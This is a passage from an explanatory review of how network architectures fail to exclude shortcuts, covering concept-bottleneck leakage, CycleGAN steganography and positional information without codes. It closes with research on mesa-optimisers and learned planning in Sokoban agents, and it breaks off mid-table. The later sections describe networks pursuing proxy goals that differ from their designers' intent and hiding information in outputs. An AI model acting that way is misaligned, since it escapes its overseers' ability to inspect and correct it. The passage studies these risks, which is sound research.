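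Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving or resizing a picture slightly could drastically change a network's answer. They traced the problem to downsampling, the step in which a network keeps only some of its responses, such as every second one. By the sampling theorem, this is safe only if the responses contain no detail too fine for the new spacing, a condition most convolutional networks were not designed to meet. Detail that is too fine turns into a false coarse pattern, an effect called aliasing.

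*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) gives a short example. Max pooling takes the larger number in each successive pair:

| Input | After max pooling |
|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |

The second row is the first shifted one place to the left, with wraparound. Its pooled average is 1 instead of 0.5, so the rows still differ even if the network then averages over all positions. The cue here is whether the pattern starts at an odd or an even pixel, which does not depend on the border.

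Pooling of this kind is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result. The proposed fix blurs the maximums before discarding any. If each result becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the two pooled rows are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which differ by at most 0.25 instead of 1. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) points out that blurring doesn't fully remove the dependence on position, and proves that its own downsampling method does.

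*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) instead has the network select which responses to keep. In the example, it can keep either the odd or the even positions, which gives 0 1 0 1 for one set and 1 1 1 1 for the other. Always keeping the set with the larger responses gives 1 1 1 1 for both inputs. The method achieves perfect invariance, but the researchers tested it on images that wrapped around, so that whatever left one side came back on the other. When a real camera moves, new scenery enters the picture, and the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

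Azulay and Weiss found that training on shifted copies of images made networks invariant to shifts only for images very similar to typical training images. Neither this training nor the usual architecture gave the invariance that people had assumed, and Azulay and Weiss considered the problem unsolved.

### What a network can learn from small patches

Limiting receptive fields is a firmer restriction. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets by replacing many of the 3-by-3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 filters, which can't widen a receptive field. Each final unit receives a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide and scores it for every class. The network then averages the scores over all patches.

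A BagNet therefore can't use the arrangement of patches across the image, whatever its training data. If hiding a bicycle's front wheel lowers the "bicycle" score by 3 and hiding its saddle lowers it by 2, hiding both must lower it by 5, provided no patch covers parts of both. Five separate wheels would count as stronger evidence of a bicycle than a whole bicycle would. Patches at the image border can still carry some information about position, as Kayhan and van Gemert found, but the network can't detect whether the wheels are attached to a frame.

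The restriction reduced accuracy less than one might expect. The network's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures with patches 33 pixels wide, and for 80.5% with patches 17 pixels wide. The second result is about the same as that of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images in 2012.

The networks still used many local shortcuts, which narrow receptive fields could not exclude. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for photographs. They identified book jackets mainly by the text on them and confused them with T-shirts and websites that also had text. The narrow receptive fields did make these shortcuts easier to find. Because the score is an average over patches, Brendel and Bethge could calculate exactly how much each patch contributed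 and look at the most influential ones.

Some networks make little use of the large-scale arrangement of a picture even when their architecture allows it. Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures to destroy their overall shapes but keep their local textures. The accuracy of VGG-16, which isn't restricted to local features, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. When the researchers hid several parts of a picture more than about 30 pixels apart, the combined effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the separate effects, as in a BagNet. Deeper networks departed further from this sum. Restricting VGG-16 to local features would therefore mostly have excluded something that training on ImageNet had not led it to rely on. This may not hold for other tasks, because Brendel and Bethge suspected that ImageNet requires only local features.

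### How pooling affects which patterns training finds

Architecture can also determine which of several equally simple patterns a network learns. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, created many datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images that differed only in the pattern to be learned. Each image x had the form

x = εyv + w,

where v is the pattern, y is the label (+1 or −1), ε is the strength of the pattern and w is random noise that doesn't overlap with it. The patterns were waves of light and dark stripes of different widths and directions. In the main test, ε was 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 3.

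For each dataset, a single weighted sum of the pixels separates the two classes. Logistic regression, a simple method that learns such a sum, was nearly perfect on all of them, but the four convolutional networks were not. Three of the four, including a large one called DenseNet, learned almost all of their 10,000 training images whatever the pattern, but for many patterns they did poorly on new images because they had memorised the noise. Without their pooling layers, the networks did about equally well on every pattern.

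Pooling loses some of the patterns. If a row of pixels has the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1, averaging neighbouring pairs gives 0, 0 and erases it, while +1, +1, −1, −1 becomes +1, −1 and survives. Patterns that survive may still be mixed with noise from other patterns.

A filter placed before the pooling can remove that noise. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues calculated that, in a simplified linear network with such a filter, the best possible accuracy was the same for each pattern. But the network learned the right filter much more slowly for some patterns than for others. So pooling can keep a network from learning a pattern even when suitable weights exist.

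These results also bear on Gwern's suggestion about brightness, because uniform brightness is the broadest possible pattern. The researchers ranked the patterns that each architecture favoured, and their laboratory, LTS4, notes in a summary that most convolutional networks seem to favour broad, slowly varying patterns.

Weight sharing gives another reason to doubt the suggestion that convolution steers a network away from brightness. If an image wraps around, some shift turns any wave's light stripes into dark ones. The two classes are then shifted copies of each other, and a network that fully ignored position could not tell them apart. Uniform brightness is the only one of these patterns for which no such shift exists, so that network could learn brightness but none of the stripes. The real networks learned some of the stripes only because they did not fully ignore position. This does not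 establish how often a network trained on photographs of tanks would choose brightness over shape.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ranked the directions for an architecture without training any networks. They generated many networks with random weights, measured how sensitive each one's output was to small changes in the input, and found the directions of change with the largest average effect. They called the ranked list the architecture's *neural anisotropy directions*. They then trained networks on patterns from the list, and accuracy on new images fell steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

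*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) reports a related effect of the functions a network applies inside its layers. The usual functions act on each unit separately, so the directions that correspond to single units have a special role. During training, many more of the network's representations lined up with these directions, while the alignment stayed much weaker throughout with functions that treat all directions alike. The choice of function affects how a network stores a feature, and so whether a designer can find it by inspecting units one at a time, but it doesn't prevent the feature from forming.

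Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also planted a shortcut in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture very slightly along chosen directions from the list, in a way that revealed its class, and left the test pictures unaltered. A ResNet-18 trained with directions from the top of the list relied on the shortcut and did very badly on the test pictures. With directions from the bottom, it classified them almost as well as if there had been no shortcut. The alteration was equally strong and informative in both cases, so the architecture's bias toward some directions determined whether the network learned the shortcut.

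This result is more hopeful than the leaks at the border, because designers can check a planned architecture's preferences before training it. But they would have to know the shortcut's direction, and many shortcuts, such as an angler's fingers, don't correspond to a fixed pattern of pixels. The list is also only an order of preference. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues think a network starts with the directions near the top and moves down the list until it can fit the training data. If so, a shortcut near the bottom stays unlearned only while the other features are enough to fit the training labels.

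## Experiments with bottlenecks, modules and sparse wiring

Local connectivity can't exclude a shortcut that fits inside a small patch, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. A designer can instead restrict what one part of a network passes to another, so that the mark can't affect the decision even if it enters the network. But the parts usually train together, and training rewards them for passing on any information that reduces the error. In most experiments so far, the values passed between parts could carry more information than the designer intended, and the networks used that extra capacity.

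### Concept scores that carry more than their concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* makes every prediction through a list of human-named concepts. One network, the scorer, gives each concept, such as "bone spurs", a score from 0 to 1. Another network, the predictor, receives only these scores and gives the answer, such as how severe a patient's arthritis is. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes how to convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training those units to match people's labels. A doctor can then read the scores and correct a wrong one. The predictor should be unable to use a hospital's mark on the image, because the mark isn't one of the listed concepts.

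But the scores are fractions, and a fraction can hold much more than a yes or a no. Suppose bone spurs are the only concept, and half the X-rays of each kind carry the mark:

| Bone spurs | Hospital's mark | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0.03 | 0 |
| No | No | 0.01 | 0 |

Every rounded score is correct, so the scorer appears to have learned the concept perfectly. But the predictor can also tell which X-rays have the mark, because their scores are 0.02 higher. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this kind of leakage as

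I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the answer, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the fractional scores, and H the uncertainty that remains about y, in bits. If the mark perfectly predicts a yes-or-no diagnosis in the training data and bone spurs don't predict it at all, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so one full bit leaks.

Designers often train both networks jointly to reduce the prediction error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much the concepts matter. A common measure of concept error is −ln p, where p is the probability that the scorer gives to the correct label. This is 0.010 for a score of 0.99 and 0.030 for 0.97, so encoding the mark raises the average concept error by only 0.010. The prediction error, however, can fall from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to nearly 0, so the leak lowers the total error for any λ below about 68. With a larger λ,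 the scorer can move the two scores closer together, for example to 0.999 and 0.998, and the predictor can compensate with larger weights.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for such leaks in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using X-rays with ten expert concepts. They trained models with only one concept each. If the bottleneck works, each model should do about as well as a predictor given the true value of its concept.

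| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer and predictor trained jointly | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Predictor trained on the finished scorer's output | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Predictor trained on true concept values | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values in place of the scorer | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single concept was almost as good as all ten, so its score must have carried much more than the concept.

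A score can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of bird photographs influenced each concept, and found that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. In that dataset, every picture of a species has the same concept labels, so a model could score the wing pattern correctly by recognising the species from its beak. The researchers warned that their mapping methods might not suit such models. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a clearer example of a shortcut, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" to help predict "male".

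### Attempts to close the leak

One repair is to train the scorer before the predictor, so that the scorer isn't rewarded for passing on extra information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A predictor then had to tell odd digits from even ones. Using only those values, it should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

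The scores leaked information because they depend on how close an image is to the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 may get a higher score for "is a 4" than a 0 does, because it looks more like a 4. The scorer therefore passes on some information about how the data is laid out, even if it was trained without reference to the predictor's task.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried giving the model a spare unit for anything missing from the list of concepts. The task was to say whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, and the model had labels for only two of them. Those two settle the answer when they agree, but when they differ it depends on the third. In a quarter of the pairs made up of one positive and one negative case, the two labelled concepts differ in both cases, so a predictor given only their true values can do no better than chance. Its probability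 of ranking a positive case above a negative one is therefore at most 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model without a spare unit reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third concept. Adding the spare unit didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't consistently represent the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the other two.

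A further repair, concept whitening, forces the internal representations of different concepts to be uncorrelated. This doesn't separate the concepts, because uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, yet x determines x². Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of their concepts from any of the whitened representations.

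Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 reduces leakage compared with leaving them fractional. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), fractional scores gave high accuracy on two datasets whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Rounding lowered the accuracy to about 0.5, the level expected from uninformative concepts. Averaging several sets of fractional scores brought some of the leakage back.

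Researchers disagree about how well this repair works. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, argue that a model can't leak if it rounds its scores and trains its scorer and predictor independently. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns of leaks through irrelevant concepts.

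The scorer's mistakes explain the disagreement. If every rounded score is correct, the predictor receives only the true concepts, but the pattern of any mistakes can carry additional information. A long list of concepts leaves plenty of room for this. The bird dataset has 112 yes-or-no concepts, and eight would be enough to give each of the 200 species its own code. Independent training removes the incentive to use mistakes as a code, but they may still reveal something by accident. Even with a perfect scorer, the predictor can use whatever the true concepts imply. For example, if bone spurs are more common in older patients, it can partly infer age from them.

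### Incomplete lists and weak predictors

Accuracy on the concepts doesn't reveal how much leaks. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare how much each score reveals about the answer with how much the true concept does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Researchers compared two concept bottleneck models, which classified pictures of simple 3D shapes using only their predicted scores for a set of concepts. Both models had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers replaced all the scores with the true concept values, one model remained perfect, but the other's accuracy fell to about a third because it had relied on details of the scores that the true values lack. A designer can run the same check on any concept bottleneck model, although a good result doesn't prove that the scores carry no extra information.

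Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as λ rose, but it never reached zero in models with fractional scores. Training often went wrong when λ was above about 10. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a predictor that was too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine.

A small example illustrates how leakage makes up for a weak predictor. Suppose the answer should be "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and the predictor can only add up the scores and compare the total with a threshold. As with the perceptron, no such sum works on the true values. But the scorer can shift its scores without changing any rounded value:

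| True concepts | Scores | Total | Above 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | No |
| Yes, no | 0.99, 0.45 | 1.44 | Yes |
| No, yes | 0.45, 0.99 | 1.44 | Yes |
| Yes, yes | 0.55, 0.55 | 1.10 | No |

The scorer has performed the computation meant for the predictor, and the result is hidden in the scores. A designer who chose a simple predictor to keep the reasoning visible would therefore draw the wrong conclusions about that reasoning from the predictor's weights.

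Some newer designs deliberately let more information through the bottleneck. *Concept embedding models* represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged, so most of its accuracy can't have depended on those concepts.

Leakage measures also need care. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM had a leakage score of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer from the picture rather than from its concepts, so no information leaks through the concepts into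 the decision.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should allow some leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify bird species from only 22 concepts. A strict model was right 47.6% of the time, and one with 500 additional unlabelled units 73.3%. He also penalised the second model for errors that remained after he replaced its concept scores with the true values. It then responded well to corrections and gave its largest weights to almost the same concepts as the strict model.

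This is a good argument for a designer who wants accurate predictions that people can correct, but not for one who wants to exclude a feature, because 500 unlabelled units could easily carry a hospital's mark. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks and sets them aside. To keep the mark out, the designer needs rounded scores, an accurate scorer trained separately, and concepts that don't themselves reveal the mark. If those concepts aren't enough for the task, the model will lose accuracy.

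### A photograph hidden in a map

An image can also be a bottleneck. CycleGAN, an image translator from 2017, learns to convert between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs. One network turns photographs into maps and another turns maps into photographs. Training rewards them when other networks classify their results as realistic, and when a photograph turned into a map and back matches the original. The hope was that the map would carry the photograph's content through its roads, buildings and parks.

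In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof looked plain grey in the map generated from it, yet the photograph reconstructed from that map had all the dots in the right places. When they increased the map's contrast, they found fine variation in areas that had looked blank.

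They then altered the map to find where the information was. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did. JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that changed little from one pixel to the next did much less harm, so most of the hidden detail was in faint differences between neighbouring pixels.

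Chu and colleagues also showed that the hidden signal controlled the reconstruction. They edited a tree into a grass field at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees.

A map has ample room for such a signal. If it is 256 pixels wide and high with three colour values per pixel, it contains 196,608 numbers. Each number can encode one bit by being raised a single level or left unchanged, which gives about 24 kilobytes in total, enough for a compressed photograph of that size. Training also strongly favoured using this room, because many photographs correspond to the same map and the system could return the right one only if the map contained extra information.

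Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an additional channel for the missing details, so that the networks wouldn't need to hide them. The details would still get through, but in a known place. To prevent that, a designer could compress every map or add noise to it during training. This would break the code that Chu and colleagues found, but the networks might learn a more robust one. A more reliable solution is to change the training signal so that it no longer rewards perfect reconstruction.

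### Position without position codes

A transformer's attention by itself ignores token order, so designers usually add position codes, numbers that indicate where each token is in the text. Without these codes, a network would seem unable to tell the first word from the fiftieth.

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares the perplexity of language models trained with and without positional encodings. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, had a perplexity of 13.10 without positional encodings, 13.05 with learned ones, and 12.51 with the best method of supplying position.

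Haviv and colleagues trained probes to read each token's position from the internal activity of the model without codes. The probe did no better than chance after the first layer, but it was much more accurate within four layers. By the middle of the network, it did about as well as a probe on the model with learned codes. The model without codes also used token order in its predictions. Its average error rose from about 4 to about 11 when the researchers shuffled the tokens before the one to be predicted.

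The likely source of this information is the rule that each token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a text begins with a start marker, and one attention head gives equal weight to every token it can receive. If the marker contributes 1 and all other tokens contribute 0, the head's result at position n is 1/n. For a text of 200 tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 101 |
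|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result with the rule | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| Result without the rule | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The rule lets later layers work out the position from the result, because without it every token would average the same 200 tokens and get the same result. The difference between results at neighbouring positions also shrinks as the text goes on, which fits the finding that the probe became less accurate there.

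Haviv and colleagues conjectured that models count in this way, and they tested one consequence. They trained models to fill in missing words, with each token able to receive information from both directions. Without position codes, these models failed, with a perplexity of 147.18 compared with 4.06 for learned codes. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes the positional information to the similarity of nearby tokens' internal representations. The rule could produce this similarity even without a start marker, since the averages at positions 100 and 101 share 100 tokens.

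Like zero padding in image networks, the causal masking rule supplied positional information that the designer had left out. Its purpose is to stop a language model from copying the next token during training instead of predicting it. A designer who removed the rule to exclude positional information would also lose the usual way of training these models.

### Separate modules without separate functions

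Designers sometimes divide a network into modules, hoping each will learn one function. If this worked reliably, a designer could remove an undesired function by disconnecting its module. But training to reduce error on the task often doesn't favor this division. Suppose a task involves two rules and the network has two modules, each large enough to learn both. Each module can learn a different rule, one module can learn both, or each rule can be spread across both modules. All these arrangements can produce the same correct answers.

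Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested modular networks on artificial data made from known rules, so that they could tell which examples each module ought to handle. They compared systems that learned how to divide the rules among modules with systems in which the researchers assigned them. Networks that had to learn the division could collapse, leaving some modules almost unused, or could mix several rules in one module. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022) summarises the finding as showing that modular systems trained end to end are not optimal. The separate modules were useful, but training often failed to find the best way to divide the rules among them.

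Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied how separate the wiring of modules must be for their functions to separate. They used small networks of two modules, each densely connected internally, and varied the number of connections between them. The modules received different inputs and had to exchange information to solve the task. Separate wiring did not in general guarantee separate functions. Specialisation appeared mainly when resources such as connections were very scarce, and only when the inputs contained separable features. It also changed over time as information flowed between the modules.

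Even a few connections between modules can let them share information. Two modules of 100 units each have 10,000 possible connections in one direction. Keeping 1% of them leaves 100, enough for every unit to send its value to the other module. Even a single connection can transmit which of ten digits is present, by sending 0.0 for a zero, 0.1 for a one, and so on. Using fewer connections makes sharing information harder, but only fully disconnecting the modules rules it out.

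The need for separable inputs is a greater obstacle when the goal is to exclude a shortcut. An X-ray shows the bones and the hospital's mark in the same image. If both modules receive the whole image, either can learn the mark. If the designer can cut the mark out, a second module isn't needed. *Gradient routing* addresses this through the training signal instead, by controlling which parts of a network each training example can change.

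### Superposition and sparse wiring

To disconnect an undesired feature, a designer first has to find the units that carry it. This is difficult because networks can represent more features than they have units, which is called *superposition*. Each feature then corresponds to a combination of units that also help represent other features.

For example, two units can represent three features. Suppose feature A sets the units to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs have equal length and point 120° apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the units' values by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

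| Active features | Values of the two units | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is active alone, at half strength when two are active together, and not at all when three are. Superposition therefore works well when features seldom occur together, which is true of most features in ordinary text. A designer can't prevent a feature from forming just by reducing the number of units, and disconnecting a unit damages every feature that uses it.

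Researchers at Anthropic tried to discourage superposition in 2022 by changing the activation function, the fixed function that each unit applies to its input. Their *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU, multiplies each unit's input by e raised to that input, then divides by the sum of e raised to each input in the layer. In a layer of eight units, if one has an input of 4 and the rest have 0, the active unit's output is about 3.5. If four units have an input of 4 and the rest have 0, each active unit's output is only about 1. The function thus weakens features that spread over many units relative to those that occupy one.

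The Anthropic researchers judged that more units had an understandable meaning with SoLU, but they also found evidence that it had hidden other features. To recover lost performance, they had added a step after SoLU that rescales the layer's output to a standard size, which can amplify the features SoLU weakened. A feature spread across units could therefore survive at low strength, and someone who looked only at each unit's strongest responses would miss it. The change made some features easier to find and others probably harder, but it didn't exclude any.

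OpenAI's *weight-sparse transformers*, from 2025, are trained with nearly all their weights kept at zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The researchers then removed every part of the network that a simple task didn't need. For tasks such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, the remaining circuits were much smaller than in ordinary transformers of similar ability, and people could follow them step by step.

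This restriction limits the number of connections but not what they carry. Training determines which weights stay nonzero, so it can keep the ones that a shortcut depends on. Depth also makes up for sparse wiring, just as it widens receptive fields. If each unit receives input from four others, it can depend on up to 1,024 units five layers down. As with the genomic bottleneck, a tight limit may even favour a shortcut that is simpler than the intended feature.

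Sparse wiring is therefore better understood as a way to find features than as a way to prevent them. Espinosa Zarlenga similarly contrasts designers of concept bottlenecks, who try to eliminate leakage, with researchers studying networks' internal workings, who generally accept it and try to trace each feature to a known place. Finding a feature is still useful because the designer can then remove it and test whether the network's behaviour changes. However, the small circuits mostly performed simple tasks, and sparse models take more compute to train to the same ability, so it is unclear how far the method will extend to large models.

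### Removing freedoms that a task does not need

A restriction is more likely to work when the designer knows the right solution and can identify parts of the architecture that the solution doesn't use. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tried this on addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so that 112 + 3 gives 2. An ordinary small transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible sums soon memorises those, but fails on the rest for a long time before suddenly getting them right. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

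Earlier research had found that successful networks place the numbers around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113. This solution uses the direction of the network's internal vectors (lists of numbers), but not their length. Yildirim therefore rescaled every vector to length 1 throughout the network, so that (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). He also limited the size of the final scores.

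In ten runs of each design, the ordinary network took an average of 54,160 passes through the training data to generalise, and the restricted one took 2,100. With a higher learning rate, which makes each change to the weights larger, the averages were 7,800 and 700, so the restriction sped up generalisation by a factor of about 11 instead of 26. Yildirim also checked how the networks solved the task by keeping only the five strongest circular patterns in each. Both still got more than 99% of the new sums right, so the restricted network had found the usual solution sooner.

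Yildirim then tested the restriction on combining two rearrangements of five objects, a task he expected it not to suit. The order matters in this task, since swapping the first two objects and then the last four gives a different result from swapping the last four first. The ordinary network generalised in eight of ten runs. The restricted network learned all its training examples but never generalised.

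That failure shows that the restriction doesn't make memorisation impossible. The network memorised 4,320 examples with lists of length 1, which can still store information in their direction, across 127 dimensions. The restriction sped up learning in the addition task, probably because it made the known circular solution easier to find, so that training reached it before spending a long time on memorisation. In the terms used for the image networks, it changed the order of preference.

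In a separate test, Yildirim forced the attention layer to give every token equal weight, so that it could no longer combine tokens selectively. The otherwise ordinary network then solved the addition task in all ten runs without the long delay. He also changed a training setting in these runs, so they don't isolate the effect of attention.

Equal attention does guarantee, however, that this one-layer network gives the same output for a followed by b as for b followed by a, because the average of the tokens is the same. This does no harm in addition, but it would severely limit accuracy in combining rearrangements. Five objects have 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 ordered pairs, only 840 of which give the same result in either order. In the other 13,560, (a, b) and (b, a) have different answers, so a network that ignores order can get at most one of the two right. Its accuracy therefore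 can't exceed (840 + 6,780) / 14,400, or about 53%, no matter how long it trains.

Yildirim's experiments used one small architecture and two mathematical tasks whose solutions researchers had already worked out. Nobody has a comparable description of the right solution for ordinary language or photographs, so a designer can't yet tell what the architecture must leave unconstrained.

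## Planning and goals inside networks not built for them

Yildirim could restrict his network because he already knew what the right solution looked like. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have no such description of the feature that worries them most. They fear that training could produce an internal search for actions that serve a goal, even if nobody designed one. Networks without a built-in planner have since learned to plan in a puzzle game, and there is weaker evidence that they have done so in chess and when writing verse. Limiting the networks' depth or memory often made them worse at the task, but none of these studies shows that such limits stopped a network from planning.

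### What learned optimisation is

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Training is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that reduce the error. The paper calls a trained network that is also an optimiser a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective may differ from the one its designer used in training.

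Whether a system counts as searching depends on what happens inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A network can play a game well by applying thousands of rules of thumb tuned in training, without considering alternative moves. Good play therefore doesn't establish that a network searches.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either objective would earn the reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent would skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

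They also offer a simple model of why training might favour search. Suppose a task has N situations that each need a different strategy. Training can do P bits of selection in total, where one bit halves the remaining options. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of these, and training spreads the rest over all the situations. Each situation then receives

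(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 100x. With ten situations, a network that doesn't search gets 100 bits for each, while one that puts everything into search gets 10. With 1,000 situations, the first gets 1 bit and the second still gets 10. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, but it is the reason they suggest narrow tasks as a way to make mesa-optimisers less likely.

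### Which architectures might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues identify only one architecture that can never be a mesa-optimiser, a table that learns the right output for each input separately. Such a table is useless for most tasks. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets has about 24 trillion positions even without walls. The table would also have no answer for any position missing from its training.

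Other restrictions only affect how likely a network is to learn a search algorithm, and some may make it more likely. A network with more capacity can represent more algorithms, so search is more likely to be among them. But a small network has to compress its strategy, and one general search algorithm can take less space than a long list of rules. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think weight sharing and sparse connections, which push training towards simple solutions, could encourage search.

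Memory between steps should make search easier, because the network can save a partial calculation and continue it later. Limiting computation should favour rules worked out during training over search. If search forms anyway, the same limit may favour a goal that only correlates with the intended one, since that goal may take less computation to pursue.

A designer can also hand-code a search and use training only to learn the objective. This reduces the benefit of learning a second search, and the designer knows where the first one is. But the learned objective can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. These arguments were all theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

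### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Sokoban using only rewards, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The best agent used a network called DRC, which keeps a grid of numbers matching the board and updates it with 3-by-3 filters. Its three layers run three times before each move. Applying nine such filters in a row lets information from a region 19 squares wide, wider than the board, affect each square, so local connectivity doesn't prevent the network from linking a box to a distant target.

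DRC also had a shortcut that pooled information from the whole board. Without it, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance.

After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels. Three networks whose structure imitated a planning method solved 84%, 57% and 56%, so building in a planner was no advantage here. DRC also solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move. This suggested that it used the time to plan, but they judged planning only by behaviour.

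Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of a similar agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet performed far better than a probe given the square's contents.

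To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the agent's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

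| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
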